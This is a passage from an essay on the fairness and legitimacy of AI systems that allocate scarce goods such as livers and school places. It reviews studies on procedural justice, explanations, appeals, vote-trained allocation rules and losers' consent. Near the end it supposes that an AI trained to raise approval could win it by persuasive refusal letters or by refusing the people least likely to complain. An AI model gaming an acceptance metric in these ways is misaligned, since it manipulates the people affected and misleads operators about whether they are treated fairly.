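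A defender could answer that simple majority voting isn't the fairest process. Under the equal-voice rule, the options a group's members favour get at least the group's proportional share of the probability, so patients with the rare disease could secure a tenth of the livers. The UK liver scheme's random draw for less common conditions has a similar effect. But a proportional share may be too small, since a patient who will die tomorrow without the next liver would control only a hundredth of the probability.

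A more direct answer is to set a minimum standard for results that every process must meet. Gabriel combines process and outcome in this way in a 2022 essay on justice and AI. He argues that when AI is used in settings where egalitarian norms of justice apply, people are owed a public justification, support for their rights as citizens, and fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off. A transplant service could first exclude every rule that fails the minimum standard and then let patients and doctors choose among the rest.

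Some floors are easy to check. Anyone with the records can count how many livers went to patients with the rare disease or how many patients died in their first year on the list. A floor that required the rule to save at least 90% of the lives the best rule would save is much harder to check, because it requires estimating what would have happened under a different rule.

The floor could be wrong. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal, and that we may be making similar mistakes. He therefore warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. This is a reason to make the floor revisable, but a floor that a majority can lower at will gives little protection to ten patients with a rare disease.

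### Who chooses the process?

If people disagree about values, they may also disagree about which process is fair. They then need another process to choose one, and so on without end. Estlund, in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, finds this tension in the work of the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Waldron holds that a majority decision has authority if the process was fair to everyone, but also that people can reasonably disagree with any view of fairness. If they can, they can reasonably reject his view of which process is fair.

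The choice of process can decide who lives. Three versions of a fair agreement give three different answers for Ruth and Omar:

| How they reach the agreement | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|
| They bargain, knowing who they are | A coin toss decides |
| Each is equally likely to be either patient and wants the most expected years | Omar |
| Neither knows which patient they will be, and they put whoever has least time left first | Ruth |

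A defender can reply that outcome targets face the same difficulty, since people can also dispute the choice of target. The regress is therefore no reason to prefer a measure of results. Committees also end the regress in practice. They can start with a process that most people already accept, such as a vote by an elected body, then use that process to improve itself. They can also look for conclusions that several fair processes share. For example, all three agreements in the table would rule out giving someone the liver because they are the hospital director's cousin.

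This reply works best if Daniels and Sabin are right that processes are easier to agree on than principles. That seems plausible when people don't know how a process will affect them, but less so once they do. For example, the Boston parents who knew how to use the old school assignment rules to their advantage wanted to keep them.

### Unequal power

An agreement can also reflect unequal bargaining power. Suppose two equally needy hospitals negotiate over 100 doses of a scarce drug. If the talks fail, the larger hospital can get 40 doses from its own supplier and the smaller one will get none. The formula for mutual benefit multiplies the larger hospital's gain over 40 by the smaller one's gain over zero and chooses the split with the largest product, which gives the larger hospital 70 doses and the smaller one 30. If neither had a supplier, each would get 50. Both hospitals gain from the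 unequal deal, but the larger one gets more only because it could get doses elsewhere.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) thinks questions of power are central to alignment. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides. A fully transparent system with a precise goal could still serve its developers or owners in ways that harm other people it affects. In predictive policing, his example, the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the software. The ethics codes that Gabriel discusses show a similar imbalance, since companies and private industry wrote the largest share of them, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in the debate.

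Contractualists can respond by changing the conditions of the agreement. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that involve deception, manipulation or coercion, but the larger hospital does none of these things. The veil of ignorance works better, because hospitals that didn't know their own size couldn't use an outside supplier as leverage. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin similarly suggest revising resource-rational contractualism to centre on impartial deliberation. An AI system could simulate such deliberation, but whoever builds the simulation decides which interests it includes.

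LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a continuing task for institutions, which should let affected communities contest a system's goals and its evaluation. Outsiders can check some of this process, such as whether patients sit on NHSBT's advisory groups, but would find it harder to check whether those patients can change a decision once the doctors have made up their minds.

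## What makes people accept an allocation

Patients who sit on an advisory group may find its decisions easier to accept even if they never change any of them. Psychologists study this effect as "procedural justice", meaning how fair people *think* a process is, whereas Rawls uses the term for processes that are actually fair.

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, trace the idea to the psychologists Thibaut and Walker, who proposed in 1975 that people consider a process fairer the more control it gives them over the evidence or the decision. Later researchers wrote of "voice", the chance to say what one thinks. People may want a voice because it could lead to a better result. But having a voice also makes a result seem fairer to them even if they can speak only after the decision is final, perhaps because they take being heard as a sign of respect.

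In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal listed six criteria for a fair procedure: it is consistent, unbiased, based on accurate information, open to correction, ethical, and representative of the people affected (summarised in Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*).

Tom Tyler, another psychologist, connected fair treatment with legitimacy in the descriptive sense. For him, an authority is legitimate if people feel obliged to obey it voluntarily. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports his finding that even people who came out worse off were willing to comply with the law if the process was fair. Other psychologists have added that the process matters most to losers, since people who get what they want have less reason to ask how the decision was made. If this is also true of AI allocators, a transplant service that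 has to turn down thirty-nine patients out of forty could still get them to accept its decisions by treating them fairly.

### Explaining the decision

In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested how much explanations help, using 929 adults in Germany. Participants imagined that an AI system was allocating tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. Each time, they entered their preferences and waited while the system supposedly collected those of 40 other people. Some participants then saw no explanation, some read a short list of the factors the system considered, and the rest read a long technical description with a diagram of a neural network. Each person received their preferred option in two of the four cases, chosen at random.

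| What people rated | Scale | Effect of getting the preferred option | Effect of seeing the task as more "mechanical" (by one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure | 1–5 | +0.83 | +0.09 |
| Fairness of the result | 1–5 | +1.44 | +0.11 |
| Trust in the AI | 1–5 | +0.65 | +0.08 |
| Acceptance | 1–5 | +0.69 | +0.13 |
| Willingness to use the AI | 1–7 | +0.86 | +0.13 |

The level of explanation had no overall effect on any of these ratings, and explanations didn't help losers more than winners. Winners rated the procedure as fairer than losers did, although both had gone through the same one.

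These results count against the idea that an explanation softens a bad result, but they don't refute Tyler. Esch and colleagues varied what people knew about the procedure, but not the procedure itself. Everyone could state their preferences, and nobody could appeal. Claudy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ötting and Maier that did compare fair with unfair procedures. Fair procedures improved employees' attitudes and behaviour, whether a human, a robot or a computer made the decision.

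An explanation can also show people that a division is less even than they thought. Lee and colleagues had 71 people, in 23 groups, divide snacks and drinks they could keep. Each person entered how much they valued each item, and software from Spliddit, a free website for fair division, proposed who should get what. The researchers then explained the method and showed everyone's valuations and total scores. Some participants became more satisfied when they saw that an item they disliked had gone to someone who wanted it. Others became less satisfied, including some who had received their first choice and now saw that they had done better than the rest.

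The Spliddit software maximised the product of everyone's scores, much like the formula for mutual benefit that Levine and colleagues propose. One participant did not object to this principle until he saw how uneven the results could be, and he would have preferred to narrow the gap between the highest and lowest scores. An operator who wants satisfied users might regret giving an explanation that revealed this unevenness, but the participant learned something true about the rule.

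### A chance to change the result

After the explanation, participants in the Spliddit experiment could change the division, first on their own screens and then together. Only 22% of the groups changed anything, but afterwards people in all the groups considered the division fair. Some had looked for a better one and failed, and one of them concluded, "Okay, I guess there's not a better way to arrange it." Talking also helped, for example when a participant explained that she wanted an item for her flight.

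This acceptance rests partly on a check people made themselves, so it is more informative than a high rating from people who saw only their own result. But every group went through the stages in the same order, and the chance to change the division came with a discussion, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The goods were also worth no more than about $5 each.

A transplant service can't let patients rearrange the waiting list, but it can let them appeal. Martin and Waldman studied appeals as part of nine online surveys in the United States, with between 384 and 538 respondents each. Respondents read short descriptions of decisions that companies made with software, such as whom to hire, which insurance claims to pay or which songs to suggest. They rated the legitimacy of each decision from −100 to +100:

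| Decision | No appeal mentioned | Appeal to a review board |
|---|---|---|
| Good result for the person | 33 | 36 |
| Bad result | −4 | 18 |
| Good result, partly based on race | −34 | −25 |
| Bad result, partly based on race | −44 | −33 |

People rated bad results as much more legitimate when an appeal was available, though still less legitimate than good results without one. But the two columns come from different surveys, and other differences between them may have inflated the effect. In the survey that varied only the decision, its result and the safeguard, an appeal scored about 8 points higher than a notice that a computer had decided. An annual outside audit scored 3 points higher than the notice, and an impact assessment scored 5 points lower.

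Some of the bad results were also clear mistakes, such as a playlist full of songs unlike those the user enjoys. When a patient loses a properly run kidney lottery, there is no mistake to correct, so an appeal might do less to help the patient accept the result.

Neither a good result nor an appeal made up for the use of race. Decisions based partly on the day of the week also scored badly (−22), though an appeal raised their score to −13. This suggests that people care about the reasons for a decision even when it turns out well for the person concerned. But respondents knew about the use of race only because the researchers told them. If an allocator uses a proxy for race and nobody notices, the people affected may say in a survey that they accept its decisions.

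### People, machines or both

Claudy and colleagues asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where a human resources manager would decide and one where an AI system would. On average, participants rated the AI as more impartial, at 4.2 on a scale from −10 (the manager is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is). Yet 77% preferred the manager. They also thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job, and one participant wrote that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm."

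In a second experiment, 369 people chose between a human and an AI for decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. This time the researchers described the human as biased:

| The human's bias | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the participant's favour | 63% | 37% |
| Against the participant | 19% | 81% |
| Unknown direction | 37% | 63% |

The preference for a human therefore reversed when people expected a bias against them or couldn't rule one out. The effect was weaker in a third experiment, with 318 people. Participants imagined that others in their profession either respected them or looked down on them, and then chose whether a human manager or an AI should interview them for a job. The AI was chosen by 19% of those who imagined being respected and 41% of those who imagined being looked down on, so most people in both groups still wanted the human.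 Participants in the second experiment were told that the human was biased and that the program would ignore characteristics such as gender and age, whereas those in the third had to infer the bias from their low status.

The second experiment also asked which procedure people would prefer if they wanted to secure the job, loan or place. Many may have picked the one that gave them better odds, and people can prefer a manager who is biased in their favour without thinking that the manager is fair.

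In an experiment reported in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), 1,598 Americans rated the fairness of procedures for admitting pupils to schools, placing refugees in towns and deciding where police should search people for weapons. They didn't learn the result of any decision.

| Who decides | Average fairness (1–7) |
|---|---|
| A human who always analyses the case as well as using an algorithm | 5.20 |
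| A human alone | 4.89 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 |
| An algorithm alone | 4.64 |

The top-rated combination did well largely because people expected it to be more accurate. Respondents thought the algorithm alone would be about as accurate as a human, so expected accuracy doesn't explain its low score. All four procedures scored above the middle of the scale, and the ratings of a human alone and a human who usually relies on the algorithm did not differ significantly.

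For organs, the best evidence on attitudes is *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 172 British adults. 69% considered AI acceptable for allocating livers, compared with 84% for medicine in general. Most expected AI to be less biased (82%) and more consistent (89%) than humans, but 73% thought it would be worse at accounting for the details of individual cases, and 62% thought it would dehumanise health care. Worry about dehumanisation predicted people's views on acceptability better than any of the other worries, while expected consistency did not predict them.

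Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues deliberately didn't ask whether people would rather have a human decide, because they wanted to avoid skewing answers against AI. They acknowledge that this may have made the answers more positive. Of the respondents, 87% wanted a transplant committee to be able to override the AI, whereas doctors could not override the UK's benefit score. An override could correct mistakes like the one that affected cancer patients. But it would also bring back some of the inconsistency and bias that respondents associated with humans, and an auditor couldn't check the committee's judgement by rerunning a program.

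Acceptance of organ allocation also matters because donors can withdraw. About 11% of survey respondents said they would be less likely to donate if AI allocated livers. The UK has recently offered about 820 livers a year from donors who died of brain injuries. If a tenth of those donors withdrew, it would lose about 80 livers a year. But some of the respondents who said they would be less likely to donate may not have intended to anyway, and people don't always do what they tell a survey.

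### Why the studies disagree

The timing of the question explains part of the disagreement. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked people to judge a procedure before anyone had won or lost, and the highest- and lowest-rated procedures differed by 9% of the scale. Esch and colleagues asked after people had learned their results, and winning alone raised the rating of the procedure by 21% of the scale. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but an operator who wants to know what people think of a procedure would do well to ask before announcing the results, and has to ask afterwards to find out whether losers will accept them.

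Average acceptance also depends on how many people win. Suppose, roughly as in the German experiment, that losers rate their acceptance at 2.7 out of 5 and winners at 3.4. If half of the participants win, the average is 3.05. If one patient in forty gets a kidney, the average is about 2.7. The second allocator would look less acceptable even though its winners and losers gave the same ratings as the first's. An operator who cared only about the average, like a developer who trains a system to win votes, could raise it by pleasing most people and neglecting a minority. Esch and colleagues warn of this risk, noting that favourable results are the most direct way to gain acceptance.

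Most of these studies also used imaginary stakes. The German participants knew that the AI's decisions wouldn't affect them, and Martin and Waldman's respondents judged what happened to somebody else. The British respondents were members of the public, not patients waiting for a liver. Only the participants who divided food kept what they received, and they could overrule the software. A real loss might make people angrier about a bad procedure or less interested in procedures, and these experiments can't show which.

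Researchers have also meant different things by a better procedure. Telling people how a system works did little for acceptance in Germany, and explaining Spliddit's method didn't by itself persuade people that the division was fair. Giving people a chance to change the result worked better, both when they divided food and when they judged appeals. This fits Thibaut and Walker's emphasis on control, though a simpler explanation could be that losers like a second chance to win.

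Researchers could use school lotteries to separate these explanations where the stakes are real. The lotteries already assign seats at random among equally placed families. A district could also randomly assign losing families to receive an explanation, a hearing that cannot change the result, or an appeal that can. If the hearing alone made losers more accepting, that would be good evidence that people value being heard for its own sake. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tests a related idea in a study of losers' consent to collective decisions.

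### Newer surveys

We can't tell from the surveys and experiments done before 2025 how many people would accept an AI allocator today. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues questioned people before ChatGPT and similar systems became widely popular. Differences between groups in the same experiment, such as those with and without an appeal, may have changed less than overall levels of support, but we can't be sure without repeating the experiments.

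Recent American surveys are mostly about AI in general. In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next decade, 42% expected a negative one, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it. Someone who expects AI to have a negative impact and wants more regulation could still prefer software to an official for assigning school places.

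Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46% in August 2026, almost the same as in late 2024, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. But over that period, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. A school district that introduced an AI allocator in 2024 and surveyed families then and again in 2026 could see similar shifts in either direction, even if it hadn't changed the allocator.

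In a national survey by the Leadership Conference, an American civil rights organisation, 75% of adults thought a company should have to show that the AI it uses in hiring, lending or housing does not discriminate. The organisation campaigns on this issue, but the answer fits Martin and Waldman's finding that neither a good result nor an appeal makes up for the use of race. A company could use different tests to show this, such as whether it accepts the same share of each group or whether it treats equally qualified applicants alike, and a system can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

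## Acceptance as a training target and as a test

A developer can also make acceptance the goal and train a system to win votes. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at the AI company DeepMind did this using a small investment game.

### An AI trained to win votes

Each game had four players and lasted ten rounds. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received between 2 and 10 each, depending on the version of the game. Players chose how many coins to put into a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players. Under an equal split, a player who puts in one coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, although the group gains 0.6. Each player therefore earns most by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

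The AI's rule competed with three written ones. Suppose the richest player contributes all 10 of her coins and the others each contribute 2 of their 4, so that the fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. The last column of the table gives the share of votes that the AI's rule won against each rival across all versions of the game.

| Written rule | How it divides the fund | Richest player gets | Each other player gets | Votes for the AI's rule |
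|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.4 | 6.4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 16 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins that players contributed | 10.2 | 5.1 | 54.5% |

To train the AI, Koster and colleagues recorded about 4,000 people playing and built neural networks that imitated how much they contributed. These simulated players also voted. Each one chose rule A over rule B with probability

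1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.4*d*)),

where *d* is how much more the player received from the fund under A than under B over ten rounds, divided by the player's coins per round. Someone with 4 coins a round who received 4 more in total under A would vote for A about 80% of the time. Another network then learned by trial and error to divide the fund in whatever way won the most simulated votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest of the written ones in simulation. The researchers tested the result on new people, added their data and repeated the process.

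The real players tried two rules for ten rounds each and then voted. The chance that a rule would govern the final paid rounds equaled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It did worst in the most unequal version of the game, where the other players had 2 coins each. In that version, only 43.5% of players preferred it to the liberal egalitarian rule. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players as referees to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but the AI won 63% of the votes against them.

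These votes mostly reflected self-interest. When players answered questions about the two rules, their view of which rule would be better for them personally was by far the best predictor of their vote. Their views on fairness also predicted it, but less well. The simulated voters considered only money, so the AI had learned how to pay enough people well, not what losers would regard as rightful.

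The richest player was always outvoted, but the majority had a selfish reason to treat that player tolerably, because they earned less if the richest stopped contributing. Koster and colleagues trained another rule on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings. In unequal games, this rule paid mainly the three poorer players. The richest then stopped contributing and everyone earned less. In a vote between the two AI-designed rules, 57% preferred the one trained on human behaviour. A patient who misses out on a kidney has no contribution to withhold, so they would not have this protection under a system that allocated organs to win votes.

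### Higher earnings or a more popular rule

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) turned to a shared resource and trained the AI to maximise players' total earnings instead of votes. An allocator started with a pool of 200 units and each round gave some to four players, who could keep or return them. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200, and the game ended if the pool ran out.

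Equal shares encouraged free riding, and the pool usually ran out. Giving players shares in proportion to what they had last returned kept 60% of games going for all 40 rounds. None of those games still had all four players taking part at the end, because anyone who once returned nothing got nothing from then on. The AI excluded such players for only a few rounds and then tempted them back with a generous offer. Total earnings under the AI were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule.

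The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated the AI. It divides a fraction *w* of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned, where

*w* = (units in the pool ÷ 200)²².

Everyone gets the same amount when the pool is full. The rule divides about 32% equally at 190 units and only about 10% at 180 units.

In the final comparison, players earned more under a retrained AI than under the simple written rule, but their earnings were more equal under the rule. They also thought the rule was fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. An operator would choose the AI for the highest earnings and the rule for acceptance. An auditor could also check the rule more easily.

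However, the comparison of ratings was not quite fair to the AI. Koster and colleagues explained how the simple rule worked, but told the AI's players only that it aimed to make them as much money as possible. A fuller explanation might have raised the AI's ratings, although explanations made no difference to acceptance in the German experiment with imaginary allocations.

### Is winning a vote democracy?

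Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh, in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name "Democratic AI". They see the 2022 work as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy is more than majority voting. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described democracy as voters choosing leaders, who then have to govern. The political scientist Robert Dahl stressed how organised groups make different parts of the public heard. In the tradition of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, citizens exchange arguments and may change their minds. The game had no leaders, organisations or debate. Sætra and colleagues worry that people will take the label literally, and that such methods could shift power from citizens to the companies that have the data and computers.

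Koster and colleagues had already rejected "AI government" in their paper. They described a way to discover policies that people might like, and left elected representatives to decide whether to adopt them. As a test of a proposal, the players' vote has an advantage over most elections, because the players had experienced both rules before choosing.

But the players could not suggest a third rule, question why one of them started with more coins, or try to persuade each other. Such discussion can matter a lot. In Boston, opinion on trading school priorities shifted within weeks, so an early vote would have recorded views that soon changed.

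### Accepting a decision you voted against

Political scientists use "losers' consent" to mean accepting a decision as legitimate even though your side lost. In an April 2026 study, Fulay and colleagues tested whether AI could strengthen it. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals: raising the minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and strongly favouring domestic job applicants over foreign ones. Participants then learned that the decision had gone against them, whichever way they had voted.

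There were four groups of 42 to 48 people. One group first spent about 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Another saw a chart of other participants' predicted views and explored at least three profiles, with recordings of people describing their experiences. The remaining groups had both or neither. The table compares those who had only one of the two with those who had neither, in standard deviations:

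| What people reported | Chart and recordings | AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how decisions were made | +0.77 | +0.19 |
| Trust in the process | +0.71 | +0.19 |
| Feeling heard | +0.29 | +0.51 |
| Willingness to abide by decisions | +0.34 | +0.11 |

The chart and recordings clearly improved trust and understanding, but the evidence that they made people more willing to abide by decisions is weaker (p = 0.06). There was no reliable effect on the most direct question, whether people would still adhere to decisions they disagreed with. The interview made people feel heard but did not reliably make them more willing to abide by decisions. It also seemed to weaken the benefit of the recordings, perhaps because people who had invested more in the process reacted more negatively to losing.

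In later conversations with 22 participants, their willingness to abide by a decision depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. One participant said of the majority's support, "That's not a reason." Another would respect the decision but still wanted to protest and write letters. A third, a self-described "rule follower", would go along with it "if you don't have a choice", which sounds more like resignation than consent.

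The study also shows that people can trust a vote that never took place. The experiment required every participant to lose, so the researchers fixed each result in advance and selected profiles whose average support matched it. Yet people given the chart and recordings rated their trust in the legitimacy of the votes about 1.5 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than people given neither. After hearing their own recording, one participant correctly decided that the profiles were genuine, but the researchers had chosen which ones to display. A participant who saw no chart suspected, correctly in the case of the results, that the process was "rigged".

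### Does recognition make power legitimate?

Some writers nevertheless treat legitimacy as a matter of what people believe. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes it as recognition by the people subject to a power. Good performance doesn't guarantee that recognition. Social media companies gave people many more ways to publish and organise, but the public still asked why a few firms should set the rules for speech. Recognition also has practical value because voluntary compliance, lasting policies and organ donation depend on it.

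Some philosophers favour fair processes because people disagree about values, and that disagreement also lends this view some support. If experts can't settle what is just, the people who live under a rule seem a better guide than whoever designed it.

Abiri distinguishes recognition from liking the result and proposes three ways to encourage recognition. Institutions that people already regard as speaking for them should make the rules. They should publish those rules in a stable form that ordinary people can learn. People affected by a decision should be able to get a prompt, impartial review that can change it.

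Stone and Mittelstadt give a reason to think that legitimacy can't consist only of recognition. Someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate means that the police have no right to use it, which could be true even if everyone else approved. Believing that a power is legitimate means believing that it meets some standard, so the belief can't itself be the standard. Abiri could reply by appealing to the sociological sense of "legitimacy", but that leaves open whether the power is justified.

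People may also recognise a power for poor reasons. Abiri cites research in China which found that legal form made policies, even online censorship, seem more legitimate despite the lack of guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect than legal form. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations gain deference through consultations and review boards that change little.

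An AI trained to raise acceptance could learn to persuade people instead of treating them better. In the 2022 game, the AI could win votes only by dividing coins differently, because it couldn't talk to the players. A language model that assigns school places and also writes the refusal letters could raise approval by writing more persuasive letters, without changing any child's place.

Low acceptance also doesn't prove that an allocator produces bad results or is run unfairly. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) concludes that people may reject a system even if it produces good results and its operators run it fairly and openly.

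A defender of the acceptance standard might count only acceptance that is free and informed. This would exclude people's trust in staged votes and perhaps the resignation of the "rule follower". But somebody then has to decide what people need to know and which alternatives they must have, so the standard no longer rests on acceptance alone.

### What 80% approval can hide

Even free and informed approval may come mainly from those who benefit. Suppose 1,000 families apply to a district's popular schools, which have room for 800:

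| | Families | Approve of the process | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a place | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Refused | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The district can truthfully report 80% approval. If half of the refused families move away before the survey, and their opinions match those of the refused families who stay, the figure rises to 780 out of 900, or 87%. This problem is worse for organs, since patients who died waiting can't answer.

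Low approval among the families refused doesn't prove that the rule wrongs them, because people can also resent losing a fair lottery. But if the rule refused the 200 families because of their race, the approval of the other 800 would not justify it.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest that designers could add constraints to protect particular groups. A developer might require an approval rate of at least 50% among people who are refused. But a system trained to meet that requirement could learn to refuse the families least likely to complain, perhaps because they are used to being turned down. Approval among people who are refused is more informative as a check on a system that wasn't trained to raise it.

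### How to measure acceptance

Stone and Mittelstadt think public belief is worth measuring even though it is only a rough guide to whether a power is justified. Organisations need public support, so poor ratings can force them to change, as campaigns over sweatshop labour did with Nike and Apple.

A survey should include everyone who applied, follow up with those who have left, and report the answers of winners and losers separately. It should also reach people who never applied because they expected a refusal. A survey about organ allocation should also include potential donors.

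Interviewers should ask the same people whether they approve before and after the results. Suppose 90% of the eventual losers approve beforehand and 20% afterwards. Those who changed their minds may have approved only because they hoped to win, or they may have learned something about the process from losing. Interviewers could ask them which. When players in the 2022 game voted, they already knew who had the most coins. The researchers could also have asked them to choose between written descriptions of the rules before handing out the coins. That would have been closer to a choice behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

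Researchers should compare what people say with what they do. Nobody in the losers' consent study had to obey a decision, so it measured only stated willingness. Real behaviour is better evidence, but it is easy to misread:

- Few appeals could mean that people accept their results, don't know they can appeal, or think it is pointless. A district could offer help with appeals to a random half of the refused families. If many more of them appealed, the silence of the others would be poor evidence of acceptance.
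- Withdrawal is informative only if people can afford to leave. A donor can withdraw from an organ scheme much more easily than a patient can.
- A family that loses a school lottery and enters it again for a younger child may still trust it, or may have no other way to get a good school.

The 2025 game is a cleaner test of renewed participation, because players could keep everything they received. In a further experiment where groups played three games in a row, total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI and fell under the proportional rule. This suggests that experience with the AI made players more willing to cooperate, though they may simply have learned that cooperating earned them more.

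To test whether approval survives full information, researchers could give a random part of the sample a detailed account of the allocator before asking their opinion. The account should explain who chose the rule, how it works, what its known faults are, and who would do better under the main alternatives. The operator's critics should help write it. If approval is much lower in this group, the others' approval depends partly on what they don't know. Approval could also be higher in the informed group. Abiri cites work by the political scientist James Fishkin suggesting that people may accept hard trade-offs more readily after studying and discussing them.

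Such an account of the UK liver scheme could have explained the five-year cap from the start, but could not have described the fault that affected cancer patients until somebody found it.
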